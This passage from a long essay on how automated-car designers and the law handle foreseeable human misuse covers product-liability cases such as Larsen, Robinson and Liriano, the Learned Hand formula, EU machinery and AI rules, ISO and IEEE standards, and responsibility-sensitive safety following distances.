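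Suppose a car can swerve, with a 2 percent chance of hitting a cyclist who is riding lawfully, or stay in lane, with a 3 percent chance of hitting a jaywalker, and that either collision would be equally harmful. To minimise overall risk, the car should swerve. But if the jaywalker's risk is weighted by r = 0.5, it counts as only 1.5 percent, so the car stays in lane. That makes the cyclist safer but raises the chance that someone gets hurt from 2 to 3 percent.

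Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how large r should be. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios but left responsibility out, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They also acknowledge the moral difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is fleeing for their life, though software may be unable to tell the two apart.

### Whether cautious cars encourage rule-breaking

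Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that taking responsibility into account will deter misconduct. They worry that pedestrians will run in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop.

The urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed this possibility in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He modelled an encounter at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first but the worst outcome is that neither gives way. Pedestrians often hesitate even when they have priority, because a human driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop.

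A simplified version shows how automation changes the game. Let g be the pedestrian's gain from not waiting, c the cost of being hit and p the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile if

(1 − p)g > pc, or equivalently p < g / (g + c).

If being hit is a million times worse than waiting, crossing is worthwhile only when the chance of being hit is below about 1 in a million. Pedestrians can't count on odds that low with human drivers, but they might come to expect them with automated cars, and then they could cross whenever they liked. Millard-Ball concluded that this could slow automated cars in cities and discourage people from adopting them, though it could also lead to neighbourhoods designed more around walking.

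The model supports the compliance assumption less than it may seem to. People take advantage of the car because they are confident it will stop. A car that predicts legal behaviour gives them much the same confidence, because it reacts as soon as it detects a violation. To deter them, a designer would have to raise p noticeably, so that cars sometimes hit people they could have avoided. Althoff's group does not propose this. Also, a pedestrian who makes the car stop at a crosswalk may be using a legal right.

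Field evidence is mixed. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty, and studied 67 people who encountered it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross. But these were brief first encounters, so people had no chance to learn that the car would always stop.

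Some people have since exploited or attacked robotaxis. The New York Times reported at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vans in Chandler, Arizona, in a 2018 article. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside, who could not drive away. This last case is the closest to Millard-Ball's prediction, because the men relied on the car not to drive into them. None of these incidents shows that ordinary pedestrians cross more recklessly.

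Injury figures are more reassuring. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with benchmarks for human drivers, and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers did not count how often people stepped out in front of the cars, but if people did so more often, the cars evidently coped. Waymo has also said that it made its cars more assertive to handle busy traffic, so excessive caution did cause practical problems. That is a reason to improve the cars' judgement about when to yield, but not to leave rule-breakers out of their world model.

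### Harm to people who did not break the rule

Arguments from fairness and deterrence work best when the person who breaks the rule is also the one who gets hurt, but often someone else is hurt. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reports that 1,149 people died in US crashes involving red-light running in 2022. About half were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles that the red-light runners hit. A car that assumes everyone stops at red lights exposes its own passengers to the same danger.

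Responsibility for a crash can also be divided. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries. The child ran out without warning, but the SUV's driver had helped to create the danger by blocking the view.

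German courts use the reliance principle to help decide whether a driver was at fault, but the keeper of a car must generally compensate an injured pedestrian even when the driver did nothing wrong. A court can reduce the award if the pedestrian was careless, though generally not if the pedestrian is a child under ten.

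## The view that designers must anticipate foreseeable misuse, as courts developed it

American courts once allowed car makers to design only for proper use, much as Althoff's group allows an automated car to plan only for lawful behaviour. From the 1960s on, most courts adopted a broader duty covering any use a maker should expect, intended or not. They did not require makers to prevent all foreseeable misuse.

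Many of the leading cases come from the federal courts of appeals, known as circuits, which apply state law in disputes between citizens of different states. The judges often decided only whether a jury could hear the claim, so a ruling for the injured person did not always mean the product was defective.

### From intended use to foreseeable use

Roy Evans died in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car hit its left side at an intersection and the side collapsed on him. The station wagon had an X-shaped frame with no rails along its sides. His widow argued that General Motors should have foreseen such crashes and fitted rails. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of her claim by two votes to one. The majority accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions, but held that a car's "intended purpose" did not include them. They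 added that the company also knew people sometimes drive cars into water, but nobody expected it to fit pontoons.

Pontoons are a weak comparison because few cars end up in water and pontoons would make every car worse. Collisions are common, and some manufacturers already sold cars with side rails. Judge Kiley, dissenting, pointed out that more than 45,000 people a year were dying in American traffic accidents. He would have required manufacturers to provide reasonable protection in foreseeable accidents that careful buyers could not avoid.

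Two years later, the Eighth Circuit took Kiley's side in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. The car's solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres and ended directly in front of the driver, so it passed the force of the crash to him. General Motors again argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. The judges called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic" and sent the case back to the trial court.

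The judges reasoned that nobody can use a car as intended without running a known risk of collision. They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in a crash that injures or kills someone. Collisions were also foreseeable "with or without fault of the user," so a manufacturer could not plan only for good drivers. But the judges limited the duty to reasonable care. General Motors did not have to build an accident-proof car, "or even one that floats on water." It would owe damages only for the injuries its design added to those the crash would have caused anyway.

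By 1974 the Fourth Circuit was describing *Evans* and *Larsen* as rival lines of authority. The Seventh Circuit reconsidered *Evans*, its own decision, in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977). Jessee Huff's truck had hit a guardrail and an overpass support, and its fuel tank had ruptured and caught fire. The judges acknowledged that following *Evans* would defeat his widow's claim, but they overruled *Evans* because Indiana's courts had since expanded product liability and most of the jurisdictions that once followed it had rejected it.

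### Ordinary misuse at home and on the road

Drivers seldom mean to crash, so the collision cases did not settle what a manufacturer owes to people who deliberately misuse a product or are too young to know better.

In 1959 a mother in Virginia was polishing furniture in her 14-month-old son's bedroom and went next door for four or five minutes. She left the polish on a bureau, out of his reach, but he pulled the cloth under the bottle into his crib, and the bottle came with it. He took off the cap, drank a little, and died two days later of chemical pneumonia. The makers argued that they were liable only for injuries during the polish's intended use, which did not include drinking it.

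In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway, Incorporated* (1962), the Fourth Circuit upheld a $20,000 verdict for the family of a small child who died after swallowing furniture polish. The court said the real test was reasonable foreseeability, and that "intended use" was only a convenient way of stating it. A maker can normally expect people to use a product for its purpose, but it must also anticipate the surroundings in which they will use it. Because furniture polish is used in homes with small children, a jury could have found the death foreseeable on that basis alone. The family also proved that the makers knew of at least 32 earlier cases of pneumonia from swallowing the polish, ten of them fatal.

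A maker may have no record of earlier accidents. Faberge had sold its Tigress cologne for 27 years without a reported accident when, in 1969, two teenage girls in Maryland tried to scent a lit candle with it. One poured the cologne onto the candle below the flame, and the burst of fire burned her friend, Nancy Moran. The cologne was about 82 percent alcohol and could ignite at 73 degrees Fahrenheit, roughly the temperature that night. The bottle carried no warning, although Faberge's staff knew of the danger. A jury awarded Moran $27,000, but two lower courts set the verdict aside, reasoning that Faberge could not have foreseen anyone using cologne that way.

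In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), Maryland's highest court restored the jury's verdict against Faberge. The company had to foresee only a "general field of danger," that cologne in a home might come near a flame, and not that someone would pour it on a lit candle to scent it. For example, a woman at her dressing table could strike a match beside the open bottle or knock the bottle onto a candle.

How broadly a court describes the behaviour therefore largely determines whether it counts as foreseeable. The judges quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who observed that in one sense almost nothing is unforeseeable, and in another nothing is entirely foreseeable, because no one can predict every detail. The Maryland approach handles this better than a list of odd uses would, because it means starting from the hazard and asking whether people could encounter it in ordinary life. A designer can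 apply the same method to a model of human behaviour. The assumption that a person may be in the lane covers the jaywalker, the fallen cyclist and the child chasing a ball, so the designer doesn't have to imagine each of them.

Courts have also had to decide whether a maker may assume that users obey the law. In 1962 a Texas court heard a claim that a General Motors ignition switch was dangerous because the driver could remove the key with the engine running. Texas law forbade leaving a car unattended without stopping the engine. As the Eighth Circuit later recounted, the Texas court refused to presume that General Motors should have anticipated such illegal use as probable, which in effect let the company assume that drivers would comply.

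The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar assumption in a case about speeding. In 1976, Shelby Leleux was driving his new Mercury Cougar along a Louisiana road at more than 100 mph, with a blood alcohol level of 0.18 percent. The tread came off a rear tyre and the car hit a culvert, killing him and seriously injuring his passenger. Ford had built the Cougar to exceed 100 mph but fitted tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested for a maximum of about 85 mph. In Goodyear's own tests, about a tenth of these tyres failed within 30 minutes at 95 to 100 mph.

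In *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), Ford argued that illegal driving could not be normal use. The Fifth Circuit replied that it would be "blinking reality" to suppose that Ford could not expect buyers to speed now and then. Ford had sold a 425-horsepower car that appealed to young drivers partly because of its power. Leleux's speed contributed to the crash, but that did not bar the claim under Louisiana law at the time. The trial judge found that his drunkenness had not caused the accident, so the case is good authority on speeding but offers little guidance on drunk driving.

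It also concerned a hidden weakness that speed exposed. In 1967, the Seventh Circuit relied on *Evans* in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* to reject a claim over a speeding driver, where no one alleged a fault in the car's brakes or steering. *Huff* later overruled *Schemel* so far as it rested on *Evans*. Even so, a duty to fit tyres that match the engine is much narrower than a duty to build cars that cannot speed.

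More recently, courts have applied the same reasoning to software. In 2015, Christal McGee drove into Wentworth Maynard's car in Georgia at 107 mph while using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. According to the Maynards, she had told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 mph and post it. A lower appeals court held that a maker owes no design duty to people injured by a third party's intentional, wrongful misuse of its product. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), the Supreme Court of Georgia found no basis for such a blanket exception. The Maynards had alleged that Snapchat's maker knew users were treating 100 mph as a game and knew of at least one earlier crash, which, if true, could make the danger foreseeable. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the filter was defective. *Product Liability & Safety 2026*, a Chambers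 guide for lawyers, still presents the ruling as the law on third-party misuse in Georgia.

### When a danger calls for a precaution

Once a danger is foreseeable, a court still has to decide whether the maker should have done something about it. The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared the burden of doing so with the chance that the barge would break away and the damage that would follow. If C is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm, the precaution is due when

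C < P × L.

Hand wrote B for the burden, but here B already stands for the set of behaviours in a human model.

In a New York case, a plastics firm had cut a hole in the safety gate of a $28,000 moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. An expert testified that controls needing both of the operator's hands would have made the machine safe and cost $200. Suppose, for illustration, that a crushed hand is a loss of $500,000 and that 1 in 200 machines with such a hole will crush a hand in its lifetime. The expected loss per such machine is $500,000 / 200, or $2,500, so the manufacturer should spend the $200.

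Now suppose the manufacturer can't tell which buyers will cut a hole. In the earlier traffic notation, let d be the share of buyers who cut one and h the chance that the hole leads to an injury, so that P = d × h. If 1 buyer in 50 cuts a hole, the expected loss per machine falls to $50, and fitting the controls to every machine no longer pays. It would pay only if more than 8 percent of buyers cut holes, because 8 percent of $2,500 is $200. A manufacturer who knows that a particular customer will cut a hole should treat d as close to 1 for that machine.

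Each further precaution must also be worth its own cost. The expert proposed an alternative, a vertical gate costing $400 to $500. If the hand controls had already removed 90 percent of the risk, the gate could save at most $250 more, so the formula would not require both.

The calculation is difficult because there is no agreed monetary value for a lost hand, and C must include any loss of usefulness as well as the cost of parts. Courts therefore rarely ask juries to do it. In design cases they usually apply the broader risk-utility test described earlier. The Supreme Court of Georgia lists factors including the likelihood and severity of the danger, users' awareness of it and ability to avoid it, and the feasibility, cost and side effects of an alternative. Because likelihood is a factor, how often people misuse a product is relevant to what the maker must do, as well as to whether the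 misuse was foreseeable.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, turned this approach into a definition. Restatements are summaries of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars, and they bind no one until a court adopts them. Under section 2(b), a product is defective in design if

- a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and
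- leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe.

Some states also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

The official comments on this section treat misuse as a matter of degree. Comment m limits liability to uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, and adds that sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse. Under comment p, misuse and alteration can bear on whether the product was defective, what caused the injury and how to divide responsibility for it. In one illustration, a student climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a shelf, and falls when the bar breaks. The chair is not defective, because his misuse is so unreasonable that the maker need not design against it. This is consistent with expecting a chair maker to plan for people who stand on the seat, since many people do that but few climb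 the back, and a seat needs little extra strength to hold them.

### Foreseeing a behaviour without having to prevent it

A court can therefore agree that a behaviour was foreseeable and still find that the maker did enough. The Fourth Circuit did so in *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk*, the 1974 decision in which it compared *Evans* and *Larsen*. A Volkswagen microbus had hit a telephone pole, injuring a passenger in the front, where little structure separated her from the pole. The judges ruled for Volkswagen because moving the seats back would have sacrificed the space that made the vehicle useful, and buyers could see where the seats were.

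A California court reached a similar result in *Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018), after a driver using the video-calling app FaceTime caused a crash. It held that Apple had no duty to design a phone that people could not use while driving. The Supreme Court of Georgia described the case as one in which nothing Apple did had induced the reckless driving, whereas the Maynards alleged that Snapchat's filter had encouraged it. The California court also declined to assume that iPhone owners would ordinarily use their phones dangerously while driving. That reason is less convincing, since distracted driving is common. The stronger ground is that disabling phones in moving cars would also affect passengers, who may use them safely.

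This two-step reasoning does not fully fit the guaranteed safe AI framework, which applies the same limit e to every behaviour in the set. A developer who finds it too expensive to meet that limit for some behaviour may be tempted to leave the behaviour out, and then nobody estimates the harm it could cause. A developer following the courts' reasoning would keep foreseeable behaviours in the model and decide separately how much protection each one warrants. The limit e could be looser for behaviour that is rare or very expensive to guard against, provided that the developer records the remaining risk and the reason for accepting it.

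For example, an automated car's model could include oncoming drivers who swerve across the centre line, even though the car cannot be safe against all of them. Its designers can still give it seat belts and airbags, and program it to brake when it detects a swerve. The court in *Larsen* expected much the same of General Motors, which could not stop people from crashing into Corvairs but could have changed the steering shaft.

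### Removed safety guards

The hardest cases for the foreseeability view involve owners who disable a safety feature on purpose. New York's highest court decided that a manufacturer does not have to design against this, even when the manufacturer can foresee it.

The injured worker in the moulding-machine case was Gerald Robinson, who was 17 and had been in the job for about three weeks. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a gate that covered the moulds and a switch that stopped the machine whenever the gate was open. Robinson's employer, Plastic Jewel, wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which was impossible with the gate closed, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. In 1971 the machine caught Robinson's hand through the hole.

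Reed-Prentice's representatives had seen these holes in other machines at the plant before the sale, and Plastic Jewel had asked for a gate that would suit its work. Reed-Prentice refused to change the design and complained in a letter that the customer had "completely flaunted the safeties built into this machine." A jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40 percent of the liability.

The majority of the New York Court of Appeals threw out the verdict against the manufacturer in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). It agreed that manufacturers must design for some unintended uses, such as opening cans with a screwdriver. But it held that the machine was safe when it left the factory, and that a manufacturer is not responsible for a later alteration that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been." The majority feared that manufacturers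 would otherwise be liable for virtually every injury involving their products.

That fear is reasonable if a manufacturer would have to make every guard impossible to defeat, but it is less persuasive here, because the company knew the customer, the alteration and the reason for it, and could have fixed the problem for a few hundred dollars. Judge Fuchsberg made this argument in dissent, comparing the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child and writing that Reed-Prentice should at least have warned the workers. The majority acknowledged that workers' compensation law often bars injured employees from suing their employer, so the employer that cut the hole may never be sued by the worker it injured.

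New York's courts have since narrowed the rule. In 1986 the New York Court of Appeals let a jury consider whether a forklift sold with a detachable overhead guard was reasonably safe. In *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, a state appeals court described this exception as covering products purposely made to permit or encourage use without the safety feature. In 2014 the Court of Appeals allowed a design claim over a post-hole digger whose owner had removed a plastic shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair. A guard may be badly designed if it wears out long before the machine does.

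The most important qualification came from *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* In 1993, Luis Liriano, another 17-year-old who was new to his job, lost his right hand and lower forearm while feeding meat into a grinder at a grocery store. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but someone had since removed it, and the machine carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart had learned that many buyers were removing the guards and had begun putting warnings on its later grinders.

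The design claim failed under *Robinson*. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, then asked New York's highest court whether a claim for failure to warn could survive on its own. In 1998 the New York court said it could. It explained that a manufacturer can hardly design a product that nobody will ever be able to alter, but can often warn against a foreseeable alteration at little cost. This reasoning applies Hand's comparison to the same misuse, but with a much cheaper precaution.

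Hobart replied that a meat grinder was obviously dangerous. In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld the verdict against the company. Judge Guido Calabresi pointed out that a warning can also tell people that a safer option exists. Liriano might have known that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that it should have had a guard, or that he could ask for one. The courts applied comparative fault, which divides damages according to each party's share of responsibility. A jury assigned 5 percent to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer, and a second found Liriano one-third responsible for his injury.

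### Redesign, guards and warnings

A maker who must respond to misuse can redesign the product to remove the danger, add a guard that keeps people away from it, or warn them about it. Ford, for example, could have fitted the Cougar with tyres that were safe at higher speeds, limited the car to 85 mph, or told buyers plainly that the tyres were unsafe above that speed. The Fifth Circuit required either an adequate warning or some other way of reducing the danger.

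Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. This is sensible because a warning protects only people who notice and follow it. In the notation above, a warning can lower d, the share of people who misuse the product. A guard or a redesign can also protect people who miss or ignore the warning, because it can lower h, the chance that misuse causes harm.

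Warnings are also easy to get wrong. The furniture polish label had "CAUTION COMBUSTIBLE MIXTURE" in red capitals an eighth of an inch high. Below the directions for use, in letters a quarter of that height, it said "May be harmful if swallowed, especially by children", though a teaspoonful could kill a small child. The Fourth Circuit held that a warning must be likely to catch a reasonable person's attention and must convey both the nature and the extent of the danger. The mother had not read the warning, but this was no defence for the makers, because a better label might have caught her eye. Ford's manual had a similar weakness, since it stated that continuous driving above 90 mph required high-speed tyres but not whether the car had them.

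A good warning can shift responsibility to the user, but it also shows that the maker saw the danger. Snapchat displayed a notice reading "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive." The company cited it in its defence, and the trial court agreed that McGee had broken the chain of causation by ignoring it. The Supreme Court of Georgia counted the notice among the facts suggesting that the company could foresee drivers using the filter.

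## Foreseeable misuse in regulations and engineering standards

Courts usually decide whether a maker should have foreseen a behaviour only after it has injured someone. Engineers have to decide beforehand, and they need something more definite than "reasonable," such as a list of behaviours to design for or a number to put into an equation. EU law gives makers of machines and AI systems a general duty to account for foreseeable misuse. Standards bodies have turned similar duties into lists of predictable mistakes and, for automated driving, limits on how fast other road users are likely to move and how hard they are likely to brake.

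### Misuse in three EU laws

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use not intended in the instructions but "which may result from readily predictable human behaviour." A manufacturer must consider such misuse from the first step of its risk assessment. The manufacturer then estimates how likely and how severe injuries would be and decides whether to reduce the risk. The design must prevent abnormal use that would be dangerous.

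The manufacturer must remove hazards first, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings, much as the Restatement (Third) recommends. The regulation also tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration." Uber gave its test operators that kind of work, although the regulation does not cover cars.

The European Union (2024) chose broader wording for the AI Act. Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse as use outside an AI system's intended purpose "which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems." The mention of other systems matters for products such as a booking assistant that takes orders from another company's AI agent. The mention of human behaviour is circular, because it defines foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. "Readily predictable" is slightly more useful to an engineer, since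 it suggests behaviour that anyone familiar with the product would expect.

Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, in credit scoring, or as safety components of products such as lifts. Providers must evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them by design as far as is technically feasible. They must also test each system against metrics and probability thresholds, which they choose themselves but must set in advance. The Act ties these thresholds to the system's intended purpose, so a provider could set a strict limit for proper use and none for misuse.

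The third law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It does not define misuse separately. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. In the text from the Council of the European Union, recital 31 extends foreseeable use to "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances." Its examples are a machine user who stops concentrating and the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children. Under the same recital, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties.

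These tests could lead to different conclusions about a factory that cuts a hole in a safety gate, as Gerald Robinson's employer did. If the behaviour is readily predictable, the manufacturer must include it in the risk assessment, but a court applying the directive could still find it too unreasonable to count as foreseeable use. Another recital connects the two laws, because breaking a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption that the product is defective, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. An injured worker could therefore argue that the manufacturer ignored a predictable misuse in its risk assessment, without having to show that the misuse was reasonable.

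| Law | Behaviour the maker must anticipate | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Use outside the instructions that results from readily predictable behaviour | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable behaviour or other systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
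| Product Liability Directive | Foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

EU Directive 2024/2853 has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 3(13) or Article 9, but it removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 9 and required the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Cars were already outside Article 9, so detailed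 requirements for automated driving come from vehicle regulations.

From 2 December 2026, a new provision bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that its provider never intended for this purpose if the design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse. According to a recital to the 2026 regulation, providers must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get round those safeguards, as long as those attempts need no significant technical modification.

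The new ban sets a more useful limit on the provider's duty than the *Robinson* rule, which doesn't require designs to withstand the removal of a key safety feature. Under the ban, the duty depends on how much technical work it takes to defeat the safeguard. A provider must guard against users who get past a filter by rewording a request, but may not have to guard against those who retrain the model.

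### Lists of predictable mistakes

Engineers applying the Machinery Regulation can start from ISO 12100, an international standard on risk assessment for machinery. Certifico, a publisher of safety guidance, pairs the standard with the regulation's section on designing for misuse. The standard's 2010 edition lists six kinds of behaviour that a designer should consider. The accompanying examples here come from ordinary life and from cases discussed earlier.

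| Behaviour in ISO 12100 | Example |
|---|---|
| Losing control of the machine, especially a hand-held or mobile one | A saw kicks back |
| Acting by reflex when something goes wrong | A worker grabs at a part that is falling into the machine |
| Lack of concentration, or carelessness | An Uber operator looks down at a phone |
| Taking the line of least resistance | A cook leaves the guard off a meat grinder because feeding it is easier |
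| Pressure to keep the machine running | A worker clears a jam without switching off |
| Behaviour of particular groups, such as children | A toddler drinks furniture polish |

Most of these describe competent adults in a hurry or under strain. The list is useful because it gives the reasons people depart from instructions, and there are far fewer reasons than ways of departing. A designer who asks what the easiest way to do a job is can foresee that a customer might cut a hole in the safety gate. This is close to the Maryland court's approach in the cologne case. But the list doesn't indicate how common each behaviour is or how much protection it deserves, so the manufacturer still has to estimate both.

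Carmakers use a different standard for driving functions, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality," meaning hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Uber's software in Tempe posed such a hazard because its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers first look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle. They change the design or restrict where the function can operate, then test it in the hazardous scenarios they know about. They also search for unknown hazards through long test drives and varied simulations. This search cannot show that none remain, so developers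 have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

This analysis includes foreseeable misuse. In one method from the standard's guidance, analysts consider what could go wrong when a driver recognises a situation, judges what to do and acts. A driver using a motorway assistant might misread the display and think the system is on, judge that it can handle roadworks when it can't, or press the wrong button. A driver who understands the system might also choose to read a book while using it.

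The standard distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself trigger dangerous behaviour by the car, from indirect misuse, which makes a dangerous event harder to control. Switching on a function designed for motorways in a town is direct misuse. Reading a book at the wheel is indirect, because it does harm only if the car makes a mistake that the driver should have corrected.

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. This exclusion resembles the *Robinson* rule and has the same weakness, because a developer who labels a behaviour as abuse can leave it out of the analysis however common it becomes. For example, a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a hand sensor is acting deliberately, but the maker can foresee the trick once videos of it are circulating.

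### Limits on how other road users move

Driver errors can go on a list, but an automated car also needs to predict the movements of people outside it, which vary continuously. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, handles them with upper and lower limits. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, describe the method in three steps:

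1. Define a basic scenario, such as driving behind another vehicle.
2. Find which of the other road user's movements could bring them closer to the automated car.
3. Set a limit on each of those movements, which represents the most extreme behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable.

If the other vehicle is ahead, only its braking matters, but if it is alongside, its sideways speed and acceleration matter. One of the standard's basic scenarios is a pedestrian or cyclist crossing where there is no crosswalk or signal. For this scenario, the standard requires limits on nine aspects of their movement, including speed, acceleration and change of direction. A developer who follows the standard therefore can't leave out jaywalkers, as Uber did.

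Here, the set B from the guaranteed safe AI framework consists of all movements within the limits, however unlikely. The legal-behaviour prediction method developed in Munich also limits how road users can move, but then excludes most illegal movements. IEEE 2846 uses foreseeability as the test instead of legality.

Certad and colleagues, following ISO 26262, count an assumption as reasonably foreseeable if the behaviour is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." This definition is more concrete than the legal test, but it sets no minimum rate. Whether a rate is measurable also depends on how much data people have collected. Three hours of video may contain no emergency stops, while a million hours will contain thousands, along with drivers swerving across the centre line. Read literally, the definition would bring almost everything into B as the data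 grew. The word "credible" lets a developer include behaviour that no one has recorded yet, but it leaves that decision to the developer's judgement.

### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a well-known safety model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, presented as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in negligence law. RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. One of its five rules is that "right-of-way is given, not taken," so a car must not drive into someone merely because that person should have yielded.

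Another rule is not to hit anyone from behind. To follow it, a car needs a gap large enough to stop in even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the gap from a worst case:

1. The rear car travels at speed v_r and takes a response time ρ to react. During that time it may even be speeding up, by at most a_acc. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a_acc·ρ.
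2. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_brake. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a), so this stage takes up to (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·a_brake).
3. Meanwhile the car ahead, travelling at v_f, brakes at no more than a_front and covers at least v_f²/(2·a_front) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·a_brake) − v_f²/(2·a_front),

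or zero if the result is negative. It is enough to compare the stopping points because the car ahead brakes harder than the one behind. Once their speeds are equal, the car ahead is always the slower of the two, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 metres per second, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The required gap depends on how hard the car ahead may brake.

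| Hardest braking by the car ahead (m/s²) | Its stopping distance (m) | Required gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.3 | 32.0 | 1,940 |
| 8 | 25.0 | 40.4 | 1,590 |
| No limit | 0 | 65.4 | 1,020 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap. Raising the limit from 6 to 8 adds about 8 metres to the gap and cuts the lane's capacity by almost a fifth. Removing the limit means assuming that every car ahead could stop instantly, which nearly halves the capacity. These losses are part of the burden in Learned Hand's comparison, and they explain why designers resist assuming the worst case.

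*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), from Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, makes the same point. If an automated car had to guarantee it would never hit the car ahead, it would have to assume that every car could brake like a racing car.

### Limits taken from traffic data

Certad and colleagues tried to derive limits for IEEE 2846's assumptions from real traffic, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They used UniD, a set of drone recordings from the university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found every occurrence of four scenarios and stored the movements of the people nearby. They used the highest value in each category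 as the limit.

| Behaviour | Occurrences | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead braking | 328 | 2.01 m/s² |
| Cyclist ahead braking | 132 | 2.46 m/s² |
| Pedestrian's speed when crossing away from a crosswalk | 1,464 | 8.24 m/s |
| Cyclist's speed when crossing away from a crosswalk | 173 | 13.13 m/s |

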